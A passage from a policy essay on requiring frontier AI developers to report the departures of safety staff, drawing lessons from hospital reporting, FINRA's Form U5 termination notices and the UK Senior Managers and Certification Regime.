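A manager can offer an employee the choice of resigning or being fired. Both would trigger a filing, but the company could record a dismissal as a resignation, which reveals less. The form should therefore ask who first proposed the departure and on what date. The company also shouldn't be able to delay filing until a notice period ends. If the employee spent six months on paid leave first, the regulator would hear about the departure only after the model in question had shipped.

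Team closures need a separate filing because a duty based on individual departures can miss most of what happened. The two leaders' exits from OpenAI's Superalignment team would each have triggered a filing. But even if the remaining researchers were content with their new jobs, only a filing for the team could have shown who took over each project and whether any had ended.

Leave is the hardest trigger to justify. People take long leave because they are ill or have had a child, and the state should not collect those reasons through an AI safety form. The law could exclude medical, parental and other leave that the employee requested, and cover only leave that the company proposed or imposed. A company could still avoid filing by persuading someone to request leave. The regulator could find some of these cases by asking companies for the number of covered people absent for more than 30 days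 in a year, without names or reasons.

These laws can leave out staff at affiliates because of how they define a developer. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53 places its duties on a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A group could therefore avoid the duties for its evaluators by employing them in a subsidiary that trains no models. The statute should treat each person as staff of the developer whose models they work on, and keep covering them for twelve months after a transfer, so that a researcher whom the company transfers in March and dismisses in June still counts.

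Companies will object that these triggers turn ordinary management into compliance work. AI laboratories rename and merge teams every few months, and researchers move between projects by choice. The objection is fair for transfers, so a short record of the old role, the new role, the date and who proposed the move should be enough for those. If a legislature had to drop a trigger, long leave would be the best candidate, since it raises the most privacy problems and the company will eventually have to report a departure if the person never returns.

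Precise wording won't help if nobody notices a missing filing. A model law for hospitals, which the Citizen Advocacy Center wrote with state medical board officials in 1999, addressed this with a nil return. Each year, the chief executive would have to list every disciplinary action or declare that there were none, and the fine for an unreported action could reach $1,000 a day, up to $100,000. The Data Bank has since adopted a milder version, in which administrators attest that their hospital has submitted everything reportable (NPDB, *Hospitals*). For a frontier developer, a quarterly nil return would fit well with the register, because the regulator could compare the names from one quarter to the next and spot anyone who had left the list without a filing. The fines would have to be larger, since $100,000 is trivial for these companies.

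In one respect, the duty should be easier to enforce at AI developers than it was at hospitals. A doctor under suspicion usually wants the hospital to stay silent, so both parties who know about the event gain from hiding it. But a safety researcher who has fallen out with management may well want the regulator to know. If the company must give every leaver a copy of its filing, a leaver who never receives one can complain. This check fails when the two sides agree to keep the exit quiet, perhaps with a generous payment, and the register is then the only protection.

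### How many filings to expect

The number of filings depends mainly on how the law defines covered roles. If 150 people at one large developer met a function test and 16% of them left each year, the company would make 24 filings a year. If the law covered only 12 named posts and 25% of their holders left each year, it would make 3. These staff numbers and turnover rates are assumptions, and a legislature should ask the companies for real figures before it chooses a definition.

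With three filings a year, a regulator can look into each departure individually, interviewing the leaver and the successor and requesting the documents behind any disagreement. But three filings are too few to show a trend. If departures happened independently and at a steady rate, six or more would occur by chance in about one year in twelve, so a doubling would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

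With 24 departures, a doubling to 48 would almost never happen by chance under the same assumptions. The regulator could also check whether testers leave faster than other researchers. Group departures would make clusters more common than those assumptions imply, so an official would still have to call a few people before drawing a conclusion. The larger number is also easier to publish, since a yearly total of three would let many readers work out who had left.

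A regulator could handle the larger number. Five such developers would produce 120 filings a year under the function test. At two working days each, reviewing them would take 240 days, or about a year of one official's time. The named posts would produce 15 filings, which would take 150 days even at ten days each. If internal role changes also triggered filings, and another 10% of the 150 staff changed roles each year, each company's total would rise from 24 to 39.

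A legislature could also combine the definitions. If the 12 named posts are among the 150 covered roles, 3 of the 24 departures would require a full filing and the other 21 only a short record. An official could use the short records to count departures and follow up on unusual ones, such as a third exit from the same team. But someone has to do that follow-up. Levine and Wolfe found 952 doctors whom hospitals had reported to the Data Bank at least twice but against whom no state licensing board had later taken any action.

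## Having the employer report the reason: lessons of FINRA's Form U5

Once a regulator knows that a covered person has left, it will want to know why, and the employer is the obvious party to ask. For decades, US brokerage firms have had to give the reason on a termination notice called Form U5, which they file with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. It replaced the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 2007, so older court cases about the form refer to NASD.

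Form U5 applies to everyone a firm has registered, including traders, research analysts, supervisors, compliance officers and the brokers who deal with customers. A firm must file one whether the person retires or is fired for fraud, so having a Form U5 on record does not in itself suggest misconduct. A duty for AI developers would benefit from the same rule, because if companies filed only after disputes, the filing itself would suggest that the person had done something wrong.

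### What the firm has to report

A firm must file Form U5 within 30 days of the end of the person's employment and may have to pay a late fee if it files late, according to FINRA's guide for firms, *Form U5*. On the form, FINRA's *Uniform Termination Notice for Securities Industry Registration* (2009), the firm chooses one of five reasons: discharged, permitted to resign, voluntary, deceased or other. It must explain "discharged", "permitted to resign" and "other" in writing, and the electronic filing system rejects a form without that explanation, according to FINRA's (2026) request for comment on its arbitration rules. A firm that chooses "voluntary" does not have to describe the circumstances, according to the law firm Bressler's article *A Question of Privilege*.

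The firm then answers yes-or-no questions on six subjects:

- whether a government body or industry regulator was investigating the person;
- whether the firm itself had the person under internal review for fraud, wrongful taking of property or breaking investment rules;
- certain criminal charges and convictions;
- disciplinary action by regulators;
- customer complaints and claims, including those settled for $15,000 or more;
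- whether the person resigned or lost the job after allegations of rule-breaking, fraud or failure to supervise others.

The firm must add a page of details for each "yes." The last question also covers voluntary resignations, so a firm can hide less by labeling an exit voluntary. Suppose a broker resigns the day after her supervisor accuses her of forging a customer's signature. The firm may record the exit as voluntary, but it must still report the allegation. If the supervisor doesn't voice his suspicion until she has left, and the firm never opens a review, it can truthfully answer "no" to both questions. Hospitals used the same gap when they warned doctors to resign before an investigation began.

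FINRA's 2010 guidance, *Obligation to Provide Timely, Complete and Accurate Information on Form U5*, requires a firm that cites a breach of "firm policy" in its written explanation to identify the policy and give enough facts for a reader to understand what the person did. OpenAI's public explanation for dismissing Korbak and his two colleagues, that they breached its information policies, would probably not meet this requirement.

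The firm must give the person a copy when it files the form. If it later learns that the form was wrong or incomplete, it must file an amendment. When an internal review ends, the firm must report the date and the findings. A named official signs to verify that the form is accurate and complete.

The person who left has much less room to respond. The form allows them a summary of up to 4,000 characters, but only about an internal review, so someone fired without a review has no space to respond. FINRA advises people who leave to check their copy and tell the former employer about any errors, but that is little help to someone who believes the employer made the errors on purpose.

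The public can see some of this information on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free website for looking up brokers and firms. In 2007, BrokerCheck took its disclosures about past dismissals from the form a broker completes when joining a new firm, so the old employer's account reached the public only indirectly. By 2010, FINRA said investors could see information from Form U5 itself on the site. People who are no longer registered but still have a BrokerCheck report can ask to add a comment.

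### What brokers' records predict

Research on BrokerCheck suggests that records of this kind can be informative. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, covers essentially all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, which included departures after allegations, settled customer disputes, regulatory sanctions and several other kinds of event. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

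This is a much stronger result than the one for company directors' surprise departures. The two are not directly comparable, because one concerns a person's later conduct and the other a company's. Most entries in a broker's record also describe a particular event, such as a settlement or an allegation, while a director's departure often points to no particular event. The study pools the events in brokers' records, so it cannot show how much the employer's explanation on Form U5 contributes to the result. Some of the repeat misconduct may also have come to light because firms watched known offenders more closely.

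Records about individual advisers also provided information about their employers. At some of the largest firms, more than 15% of advisers had a misconduct record, and firms that hired advisers with records tended to have had more misconduct themselves.

The public record is incomplete because brokers can apply to have entries removed, a process called expungement. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examined more than 6,000 requests, made between 2007 and 2016, to remove allegations. Brokers who had an entry removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. Arbitrators were therefore deleting entries that, on average, would have helped customers choose a broker. However, those requests concerned customer complaints, which may be more or less reliable than an employer's stated reason for firing someone.

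### Vague reasons and hostile ones

An employer's explanation can be vague and damaging. In April 2003, the insurer MetLife dismissed Chaskie Rosenberg, a sales representative in Brooklyn, after an audit. MetLife reported on his Form U5 that he "appeared to have violated" company policies on speculative insurance sales, in which an outsider buys a policy on someone's life as an investment. It also called him a "possible accessory to money laundering violations". Both quotations appear in *Rosenberg v MetLife, Inc* (Graffeo, 2007), the judgment that settled his libel claim. A prospective employer reading the form would learn that the accusation was serious, but not which sales MetLife meant or what Rosenberg had done.

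Rosenberg denied the accusations and said MetLife had dismissed him because he was a Hasidic Jew. A jury later found MetLife not liable for discrimination. When he found another job that autumn, he had to disclose the accusations on his new registration form, where he repeated MetLife's statement word for word and added a rebuttal. No regulator had taken up the matter, so he had no disciplinary hearing at which to contest the accusations.

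Some firms have abused the form. The dissenting judge in Rosenberg's case quoted a 1995 law review article by Wright, which called it "widely acknowledged" that employers sometimes filed false forms to retaliate against people who were leaving, or threatened to do so to win concessions. He also cited a federal appeals court's 1994 warning that immunity would let a firm blackball a former employee across much of the industry.

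The best-known accusations of this kind concern Wells Fargo. In 2016, after regulators fined the bank for opening accounts that customers had not authorised, former employees told NPR that it had put damaging statements on their Forms U5. They said they had reported the improper sales practices or refused to take part. Three US senators took up the complaints. In April 2017, the Department of Labor ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager dismissed after reporting suspected fraud, and to pay him about $5.4 million. The bank contested the order, which concerned the dismissal and did not settle the wider accusations about the forms. Although these cases do not establish how often firms retaliate in this way, they show why someone outside the firm should check an employer's account.

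Firms have also failed to report things they should have, sometimes because the relevant department did not know about them. FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting*, part of its 2024 oversight report, lists firms that did not pass written customer complaints to FINRA, and brokers who did not tell their compliance departments about complaints because they were unaware of the rule. An AI company could easily have the same problem if a researcher's manager remembers a fierce argument over a test but the human resources officer who completes the exit form has never heard of it. The company would need to log safety objections when staff raise them, and the official who signs the form would need to check that log.

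FINRA Rule 1122 forbids misleading or incomplete registration filings, according to the securities law blog BrokeAndBroker. But a firm tempted to leave something out may not expect a large penalty. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) cites a law firm's analysis, which found that FINRA brought 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, down 22% from the year before, and that termination filings were not among the five subjects with the highest total fines. The ranking doesn't show how many firms FINRA fined over Form U5, or how much they paid.

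Late discovery could become a bigger obstacle. At the end of June 2026, FINRA published an outside review of its enforcement work with 24 recommendations. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* reports that one would stop FINRA from investigating some violations more than five years old. FINRA's chief executive promised to draw on the review but warned that changes would take time. A time limit is reasonable for many offences, but an omission from an exit form may be discovered only when a later scandal prompts someone to recheck the files. For AI developers, the time limit should run from when the regulator could first have discovered the omission.

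### How defamation law changes what a firm writes

A firm that gives a specific, discreditable reason for a dismissal risks a defamation claim. Truth is a complete defence, but proving it costs money. US courts have dealt with this by giving firms a *privilege*, which protects them from liability for statements made in certain settings. A *qualified privilege* protects the firm unless the former employee proves malice, which in New York means that the firm acted out of spite, knew the statement was false, or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. An *absolute privilege* protects the firm even if it lied deliberately.

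New York's highest court chose absolute privilege in Rosenberg's case, by four votes to two. Graffeo reasoned that the form was compulsory, that NASD routinely investigated dismissals for cause, and that the form was often its first sign of misconduct. She therefore saw the form as the first step in a process resembling a court's, similar to a complaint about a lawyer to a bar association's grievance committee, which the law already protected. She added that a person whom a firm had maliciously defamed could still apply to have the statement expunged. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that had asked for the ruling, then upheld the dismissal of Rosenberg's libel claim in *Rosenberg v. Metlife, Inc*. New York courts have since applied the rule in other cases, including *Raparthi v Clarke*, where the court dismissed a defamation counterclaim over a statement on the form.

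The dissenters thought a qualified privilege was enough. They pointed out that most forms lead to no regulatory action, and that every prospective employer in the industry has to read the form, whereas a grievance committee keeps complaints confidential. They also noted that courts applying the law of Illinois, Tennessee and Florida had managed with qualified privilege. According to a letter from the brokerage industry's trade association that FINRA cites, 15 states now give firms a qualified privilege.

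Most of these disputes go to arbitration, because FINRA requires firms and their registered staff to use its own forum for many disputes between them. Courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds. Firms also get little guidance from earlier awards, since arbitrators rarely give their reasons. Between January 2017 and the end of 2025, parties across the whole forum jointly requested 34 explained decisions, and arbitrators issued 15. Firms that can't tell which wording is safe may well conclude that they should be as vague as possible.

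The table shows how the rules affect a firm that has dismissed someone for a good reason. The $500,000 cost of losing a claim and the chances of losing are both assumptions. Even a truthful firm can lose, because arbitrators make mistakes.

| Protection for the firm | Expected cost of a true, specific reason | Expected cost of a true but vague reason | Expected cost of a deliberate lie |
|---|---|---|---|
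| None | $20,000 (4% chance of losing) | $5,000 (1%) | $200,000 (40%) |
| Qualified privilege | $7,500 (1.5%) | $2,500 (0.5%) | $125,000 (25%) |
| Absolute privilege | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without any privilege, the firm saves $15,000 by being vague. If the regulator catches one vague filing in twenty, the fine must exceed $300,000 to make candour cheaper. Under qualified privilege, the saving falls to $5,000 and the necessary fine to $100,000. Absolute privilege removes both the reason to be vague and the cost of lying. A firm that stood to gain $150,000 by discrediting a departing broker, perhaps because his clients would then stay, would be deterred only in the first row.

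Expungement puts some pressure on firms even in New York, though it corrects the record without compensating the person. If arbitrators state in their award that they are removing a reason for termination because it was defamatory, FINRA deletes that reason without a court order. Otherwise, the person must first get a court to confirm the award. The arbitrators do not have to state that they found every legal element of defamation, so a deleted entry does not prove that the firm lied.

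### Proposals to change the form in 2025 and 2026

The form still carries a revision date of May 2009. In July 2025, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the brokerage trade association, proposed a set of arbitration reforms that included changes to how FINRA handles defamation claims over the form. A group of lawyers for investors opposed the package, according to InvestmentNews' *PIABA slams SIFMA proposal for FINRA arbitration reform* (2025). SIFMA (2026) repeated the request the following May and called for clear requirements for deciding such claims.

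On 2 March 2026, FINRA requested comment on several of these ideas. It asked whether arbitrators should have to find that a statement was false, and made in bad faith and with malice, before awarding damages. It also asked whether to revisit immunity for firms. In 1998, NASD had proposed a uniform qualified privilege for firms, which would have required a broker to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the firm knew its statement was false or was reckless about the truth. NASD withdrew the proposal in 2005, partly because states and courts had acted in the meantime. The 2026 comment period closed on 1 May, and any rule change would need the SEC's approval.

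SIFMA's most interesting suggestion for a drafter is to replace the written explanation with a menu of standard reasons. A firm that selected the right reasons would be protected from defamation claims over them. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules* (2026) quotes Brian Rubin, a securities lawyer, who lists the idea among the contested issues and says it is meant to reduce exposure to defamation claims.

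A menu of reasons would make filings easier to count and compare and leave less room for innuendo like MetLife's "possible accessory". But it would also omit the facts an investigator needs, and falsely ticking a box can harm someone as much as writing a false explanation. In a filing about AI safety, a company could tick "breach of information policy" both for a researcher who sold secrets to a competitor and for one who emailed test results to an outside evaluator. A menu could work for the type of departure, provided the company still had to state what the person did, when, and under which policy.

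### Turning the form round

FINRA's Form U5 is meant to warn regulators, employers and customers about the person who left. An exit-disclosure duty for AI developers would mainly be meant to warn a regulator about the company, and the company itself would write the warning. Some parts of the form would still work for that purpose, but others would need to change.

| Part of Form U5 | Use in a filing about an AI developer |
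|---|---|
| Date and type of departure | Keep, and add who first proposed the departure |
| Written explanation, except for voluntary exits | Keep, and require a short answer for voluntary exits too |
| Internal review of the person | Keep, and add when it began and whether the person had already raised a safety concern |
| Allegations against the person before the departure | Add the reverse: concerns the person raised, who received them and what the company decided |
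| Complaints, criminal charges and regulatory action against the person | Drop, unless the company gives them as the reason for a dismissal |
| Duty to amend, copy to the leaver, signature by a named official | Keep |
| Leaver's 4,000 characters on internal reviews | Replace with a leaver's statement on any subject the duty covers |
| Leaver's contact address for two years | Keep, for the regulator only |

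The most useful addition is the date any internal review began. If a company opened an inquiry in March into a researcher's handling of documents, and the researcher first objected to a model release in May, the inquiry was probably not a response to the objection. If the objection came first, that would not prove retaliation, since a person can raise a valid concern and also break a rule, but it would give a regulator good reason to ask for related emails.

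The reversal also weakens the case for absolute privilege. The New York court wanted to encourage firms to report misconduct by former staff, and the threat of lawsuits from those staff discouraged such reports. But an AI company that reports "she objected when we shortened the testing period" has not defamed the researcher. The prospect of an inspection, a shareholder lawsuit or bad publicity discourages the company from writing that sentence, and protection from defamation claims removes none of these risks. Absolute privilege would mainly help with the part of the filing where the company accuses the leaver, which is where it has most to gain from exaggerating, because a discredited witness is easier to ignore.

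Companies could fairly argue that without some protection, an employer that dismissed a researcher for a real and serious leak might write only "policy violation", and the regulator couldn't distinguish that case from a pretext. Qualified privilege seems the better compromise, since it protects honest mistakes but not deliberate lies. Damages alone would hardly deter a large AI company, so the regulator would also need the power to fine companies for false filings.

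A legislature could try to encourage candour by barring private litigants from using what a company admits in its filing. This would reduce the legal risk of answering honestly, but shareholders and injured customers would lose evidence that might be hard to get elsewhere. A narrower rule could keep the filing itself out of private lawsuits but leave the underlying emails and test results available to the courts as usual.

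A company can't report a reason it never learned. Brokerage firms often know why they dismissed someone, because they made the decision, but a researcher who resigns may give their manager a polite excuse and tell only friends the real reason. The company should therefore report what the researcher told it, what objections it has on file and what it decided about them, and label anything else as its own inference. If it has no objections on file, it can report that, but it should not be allowed to certify that the researcher had none.

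## Notices and references for senior roles: the UK regime

UK financial regulators require exit notices mainly for the people who run a firm, whereas Form U5 covers everyone a brokerage firm has registered, including its newest sales staff. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, a regulator must approve people before they take these senior jobs, and the firm must tell the regulator when they leave. A duty limited to the heads of safety at a few AI developers would resemble this regime more than Form U5.

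### Three tiers of staff

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime. The FCA supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2025), the Treasury is responsible for the underlying statute, and the two authorities write the detailed rules.

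The top tier consists of *senior management functions*, jobs that the regulators name in their rules, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of compliance. Under the FCA's rules, approval covers one function at one firm, so a head of compliance who moves to a rival bank needs a new approval. Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what they answer for. A catch-all function applies to the most senior person in charge of an area that no other function covers. A similar provision would help keep a list of AI posts valid through AI developers' frequent reorganisations.

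Senior managers also have personal duties to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules, and to disclose "appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice". A senior manager who resigns over a serious danger without ever telling the regulator about it may therefore have broken a rule before leaving.

The second tier is "certification". HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes it as covering staff below senior manager whose role could cause significant harm to the firm or its customers. No regulator approves them. Instead, the firm must assess every year whether each one is "fit and proper" for the job and issue a certificate. According to the FCA, a firm that refuses a certificate must tell the person in writing what it proposes to do about them and why. Most other employees have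 to follow only basic conduct rules.

### When a senior manager leaves

The firm must send the FCA a notice called Form C within ten business days of the person permanently giving up the function. This applies whether the person resigns, is dismissed, retires, dies or moves to another job in the same firm. The Bank of England's *Form C* (2020) requires the firm to list the functions the person is giving up and mark a reason. Some reasons require a further notification. The PRA has its own notification rules for the functions it approves.

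Temporary leave does not count as a departure if the firm keeps the job open. But if a senior manager is away for more than 12 weeks, the firm must report the absence, and later the return, within seven business days. An AI law could use the same rule for long leave.

Some exits require a faster warning. The FCA calls a Form C "qualified" if it contains information that:

- relates to the firm's dismissal or suspension of the person;
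- relates to a resignation while the firm, the FCA or another regulator was investigating the person;
- otherwise reasonably suggests that the FCA might reconsider whether the person is fit for the role;
- includes a notice of disciplinary action, or of grounds for withdrawing the person's approval.

As soon as the firm has information suggesting that it will file a qualified form, it must tell the FCA, if possible within one business day. It can telephone or email, but a voicemail probably isn't enough. If the firm gives this warning and then never files the form, it must explain why, so it can't settle with the manager and drop the matter without telling the regulator.

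The third item in the list also partly fills a gap in Form U5, which can miss suspicions that nobody voices until the broker has left. A UK firm must report anything reasonably relevant to a senior manager's fitness, even if it has not opened an investigation. But the firm still judges what is relevant, and it can deliberately avoid learning much that it would have to report.

Firms must also report on senior managers who are still in the job. A firm must notify the regulator if, because a senior manager breached the conduct rules, it gives them a formal written warning, suspends or dismisses them, or cuts or recovers their pay. It must pass on any other information material to the manager's fitness within seven business days, and at least once a year it must consider whether there are grounds for withdrawing the manager's approval. Failing to disclose relevant information to the FCA may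 be a criminal offence. When a manager leaves, the regulator may therefore already have a dated record to compare with the exit notice.

The rules require much less for certified staff. Firms update a directory within seven working days when a certified employee leaves, and they normally report conduct breaches by staff below the top tier in a yearly return. If OpenAI had been a UK bank when it dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and the three had held certified jobs, the regulator would have learned within days that they had gone. It might not have learned of the alleged breach for months, and then only if the company classed it as a breach of the conduct rules.

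Disagreement with the firm is not a ground for a qualified form, even for senior managers. If a head of compliance with a clean record resigns because the board ignored a warning, the firm can generally file an ordinary Form C. The regulator knows that an important person has left and can call them, but it can't tell from the form that this call matters more than most.

### The handover file

*The future of accountability SMCR reforms*, a guide by the compliance software company Ruleguard, says that larger firms in the "enhanced" part of the regime also need handover procedures. The FCA tells firms to consider a handover when someone fills in for an absent manager and again when that manager returns. *Senior manager handover*, by the recruitment company FD Capital, treats the handover documents as the most important product of a well-managed departure. It also warns that supervisors who receive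 a Form C several weeks late will ask who was in charge in the meantime.

At an AI developer, the handover file could reveal more than the exit notice. A departing head of safety writes it for a successor, who needs to know which tests are overdue, which safeguards are unreliable and which promises the company has yet to keep. The writer has a practical reason to be specific and does not have to accuse anyone. A law could require the company to keep the file for several years and hand it over if the regulator asks. If companies expected the regulator to read every file, though, their lawyers would probably edit them, so it may be wiser for the regulator to request files only when something else looks wrong.

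### References that follow the person

In the other half of the UK system, employers pass information to each other. The FCA published its final rules on *regulatory references* for banks and insurers in *Strengthening accountability in banking and insurance* (2016), and these rules now apply across the regime. A firm that wants to fill a senior function, certify someone or appoint a director must take reasonable steps to get references from the person's current employer and every employer in the past six years. A former employer that belongs to the regime must answer the request, however the job ended.

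The firm must also use the fixed template in the FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references*, which has seven questions. Four cover the roles the person held. The other three cover whether the firm concluded that the person was unfit for a role, whether it disciplined them for breaching conduct rules or being unfit, and whether it knows anything else relevant to their fitness. The answers cover six years, with no time limit for serious misconduct. A firm with nothing to disclose must tick "No", so it can't leave a question blank and later claim to have overlooked it.

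If the firm later learns something that would have changed the reference significantly, it must find out whether the person still works for the new employer and, if so, send a correction. This duty ends six years after the person left the firm. A firm may not make any agreement, including a settlement, that limits what it can disclose in a reference, and it must disclose the information even if it has signed one. The same rules apply to what a firm reports to the FCA.

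Suppose a bank is investigating its head of compliance. She resigns and stops work on Friday 4 September 2026. The bank should call the FCA within a business day of learning that she is resigning, and must file a qualified Form C by 18 September. A second bank asks for a reference on 21 September, so the first bank should normally answer by 19 October. If the investigation is still open and the evidence is weak, the first bank should leave its suspicions out of the reference. If it concludes in January 2027 that she concealed customer losses, it must tell the second bank, provided she still works there. Its duty to correct the reference ends in September 2032.

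The former employee has only limited protection from an unfair reference. The firm needs reasonable grounds for anything adverse, and to be fair it must normally let the person comment on an allegation first. But it does not have to show them the reference or include their reply. By contrast, a firm that files a Form U5 must give a copy to the person who left.

### What the reviews found

The regime has run for a decade, but there is little public evidence about its exit notices. Neither the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) nor the Treasury's response gives yearly totals for exit notices, qualified notices, conduct breaches or enforcement cases. Figures for approvals are easier to find. The FCA decided 99.7% of applications within the statutory three months, and 94.7% within two months, which the government wants to make the new limit. The regulator is therefore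 fairly quick to approve people for senior jobs, but these figures don't show how often an exit notice led it to a problem.

The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) says the regime is "widely regarded" as having improved the safety and soundness of firms. That may be true, but the PRA helps run the regime, and a good reputation is weaker evidence than a measured effect. Even a measured improvement could have come from the approvals or the personal duties rather than the exit notices. An AI regulator could avoid this uncertainty by publishing, from the first year, how many filings it received, how many it followed up and what it found.

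The Treasury's review received 58 responses. Many came from banks, insurers and their trade associations, which have an interest in lighter rules, but consumer representatives and professional bodies also replied. Employers complained to the FCA that slow references held up recruitment. The FCA also heard that the template might fail to draw out adverse information, which made references less useful.

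The rules help explain why references contain so little. A firm owes a legal duty of care to the former employee and to the new employer, so it can get into trouble for saying too much or too little. It does not have to investigate suspected misconduct or disclose anything it has not verified. The easiest course is often to end the inquiry when the person resigns, which leaves the firm with nothing verified to report. FCA guidance tells firms to finish investigations before the employee leaves "wherever feasible", but it is easy to dispute what was feasible.

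Other respondents had the opposite worry, that firms would disclose unproven allegations. In its response to the FCA's consultation, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) identified areas of possible unfairness and unnecessary burden relating to references and notifications. Requiring more disclosure would increase the risk of firms passing on unproven allegations, while raising the standard of proof would allow more people to leave with a clean reference in the middle of an inquiry. An AI filing could partly avoid this dilemma by having the company report what it did, which it can document, before what it suspects about the leaver.

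Several firms told the Treasury that individual accountability deters international candidates, particularly Americans, from senior jobs. They also blamed slow approvals, foreign references and rules that delay part of an executive's pay, so their complaint provides little evidence of how much an exit notice alone would deter candidates.

Firms were also unsure how the regulators used their reports of conduct breaches, and many thought they had to report immaterial breaches. Staff who do not know what a report is for are likely to fill it in mechanically. An AI regulator could send each company a short note on what it did with the previous year's filings.

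### What changed in 2026

The regulators and the Treasury opened parallel consultations in July 2025. The FCA set out its proposals in its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) and adopted most of them in April 2026. The table shows the changes most relevant to an exit-disclosure duty.

| Subject | Earlier position | Position after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
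| Time to answer a request for a reference | Six weeks, in guidance | Four weeks, in guidance |
| Person leaves during a misconduct investigation | The firm need not mention it but may | The firm should consider including it if the suspicion is material and well founded, and disclosure is fair and lawful |
| Change to a senior manager's responsibilities | The firm reports each change as it occurs | The firm reports within six months and sends only the latest version |
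| Updates to the staff directory | Seven working days | Seven for departures, 20 for most other changes |
| Temporary replacement without approval | The regulator must approve someone within 12 weeks | The firm must apply within 12 weeks, and the replacement can stay until the decision |

The FCA kept the four-week limit as guidance, although some respondents wanted a binding rule. It also dropped a proposed expansion of its guidance on when to report conduct breaches, which a significant minority had found unhelpful. Form C did not change in substance, even though the government and regulators were looking for ways to halve the regime's burden on firms.

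Two of the changes would be risky to copy for AI. If a developer took model-release decisions away from its head of safety in January and gave them back in May, a six-monthly report of only the latest version could omit the episode, even if the company had released a model in between. Under the new rule on replacements, an unapproved stand-in can hold a job for nearly five months if the regulator takes two months to decide, and for nearly six if it takes three. An AI exit filing should therefore name the person who has taken over and state whether they have the same powers.

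The Treasury's larger changes need an act of Parliament. It plans to take the certification tier out of statute, repeal the statutory duty to report conduct breaches, and let the regulators accept notification instead of requiring approval for some senior roles. The regulators could then write their own lighter rules. Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) reports that the King's Speech of 13 May, which sets out the government's legislative programme, included a financial services bill also intended to ease the burden.

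Most respondents welcomed the plan to remove certification from statute. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of yearly assessments that added little to what they already recorded, and some called the certificate a formality. An AI duty that covered hundreds of researchers and required yearly renewals could create similar paperwork of little value. Some respondents also worried that requiring fewer approvals for senior managers could leave supervisors with less insight into turnover among them.

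### The chief risk officer

In banking, the chief risk officer has the job that most resembles head of safety at an AI developer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, says in its *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) that this officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executives present. The officer should have no financial responsibility for any business that earns revenue. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal.

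If a bank removes its chief risk officer, it should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The supervisor can then ask questions that the bank would not want to answer publicly.

A chief risk officer is probably a closer match for a head of safety at an AI developer than an auditor or a broker is. An auditor works for an outside firm, and regulators watch a departing broker mainly in case the broker has done something wrong. A chief risk officer is a senior employee whose job is to tell colleagues when a profitable activity is too dangerous. Colleagues can easily come to resent that person, and the firm can easily replace them unless they have some protection. A head of safety who wants to delay a model release is in much the same position. The Basel guidelines also warn that a risk officer who helps approve a loan may later be reluctant to criticise it.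 A head of safety who signs off a model could be similarly reluctant, which is one reason not to treat their silence as reassurance.

The match between a bank's risk officer and an AI developer's head of safety is imperfect. Banks have had decades to work out what a risk officer measures, and they have loss limits and records of past defaults to work from. A head of safety has to judge AI abilities and dangers that may have no history. Two competent people can disagree in good faith about whether a test is sufficient, so replacing one with the other is weaker evidence of a cover-up than dismissing a risk officer who had reported a breach of an agreed limit.

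The principle would also have missed most of the AI departures that people have argued about. It applies when a bank removes the officer, but Jan Leike resigned, and the people OpenAI dismissed in 2024 and 2026 were researchers below that level. A company could let its head of safety resign instead of dismissing them, then truthfully say it had removed nobody. The guidelines are also not binding law, since each country applies them as its authorities see fit. A discussion with a supervisor may leave no written record to check later. An AI version should cover resignations and require the company to put its reasons in writing.

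### Borrowing from a system built on licences

The UK notices work because financial firms need permission to operate. A firm can't give someone a senior function for long without applying for approval, and an application for a new head of compliance will prompt the regulator to ask what happened to the old one. The regulator can also withdraw a manager's approval, and each firm has a supervisory contact who knows its business. No regulator licenses AI developers or approves their heads of safety. An AI statute would have to say who receives the filings, give that body the power to demand documents and interview people, and set penalties large enough to deter violations.

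Much of the rest of the regime could work without a licence. A legislature could require a statement of responsibilities for each head of safety, a notice within ten business days, an early telephone call about a dismissal or suspension, and corrections when the company learns more. It could also bar settlements from limiting what the company tells the regulator. For AI, the grounds for a qualified filing would also need to cover anyone who had lodged an unresolved safety objection.

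Exit-disclosure rules for AI developers should not include the UK's regulatory references. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a compulsory reference would let an employer that had dismissed a critic warn most of the others against hiring them. The UK's fairness rules would help, but an honest dispute over whether a researcher was allowed to speak to an outside evaluator could still appear in that person's references for six years. A developer does have good reason to ask whether someone who will have access to its model weights stole secrets from a previous employer. A reference limited to proven theft or sabotage would provide that information without passing on disputes over communication or loyalty.

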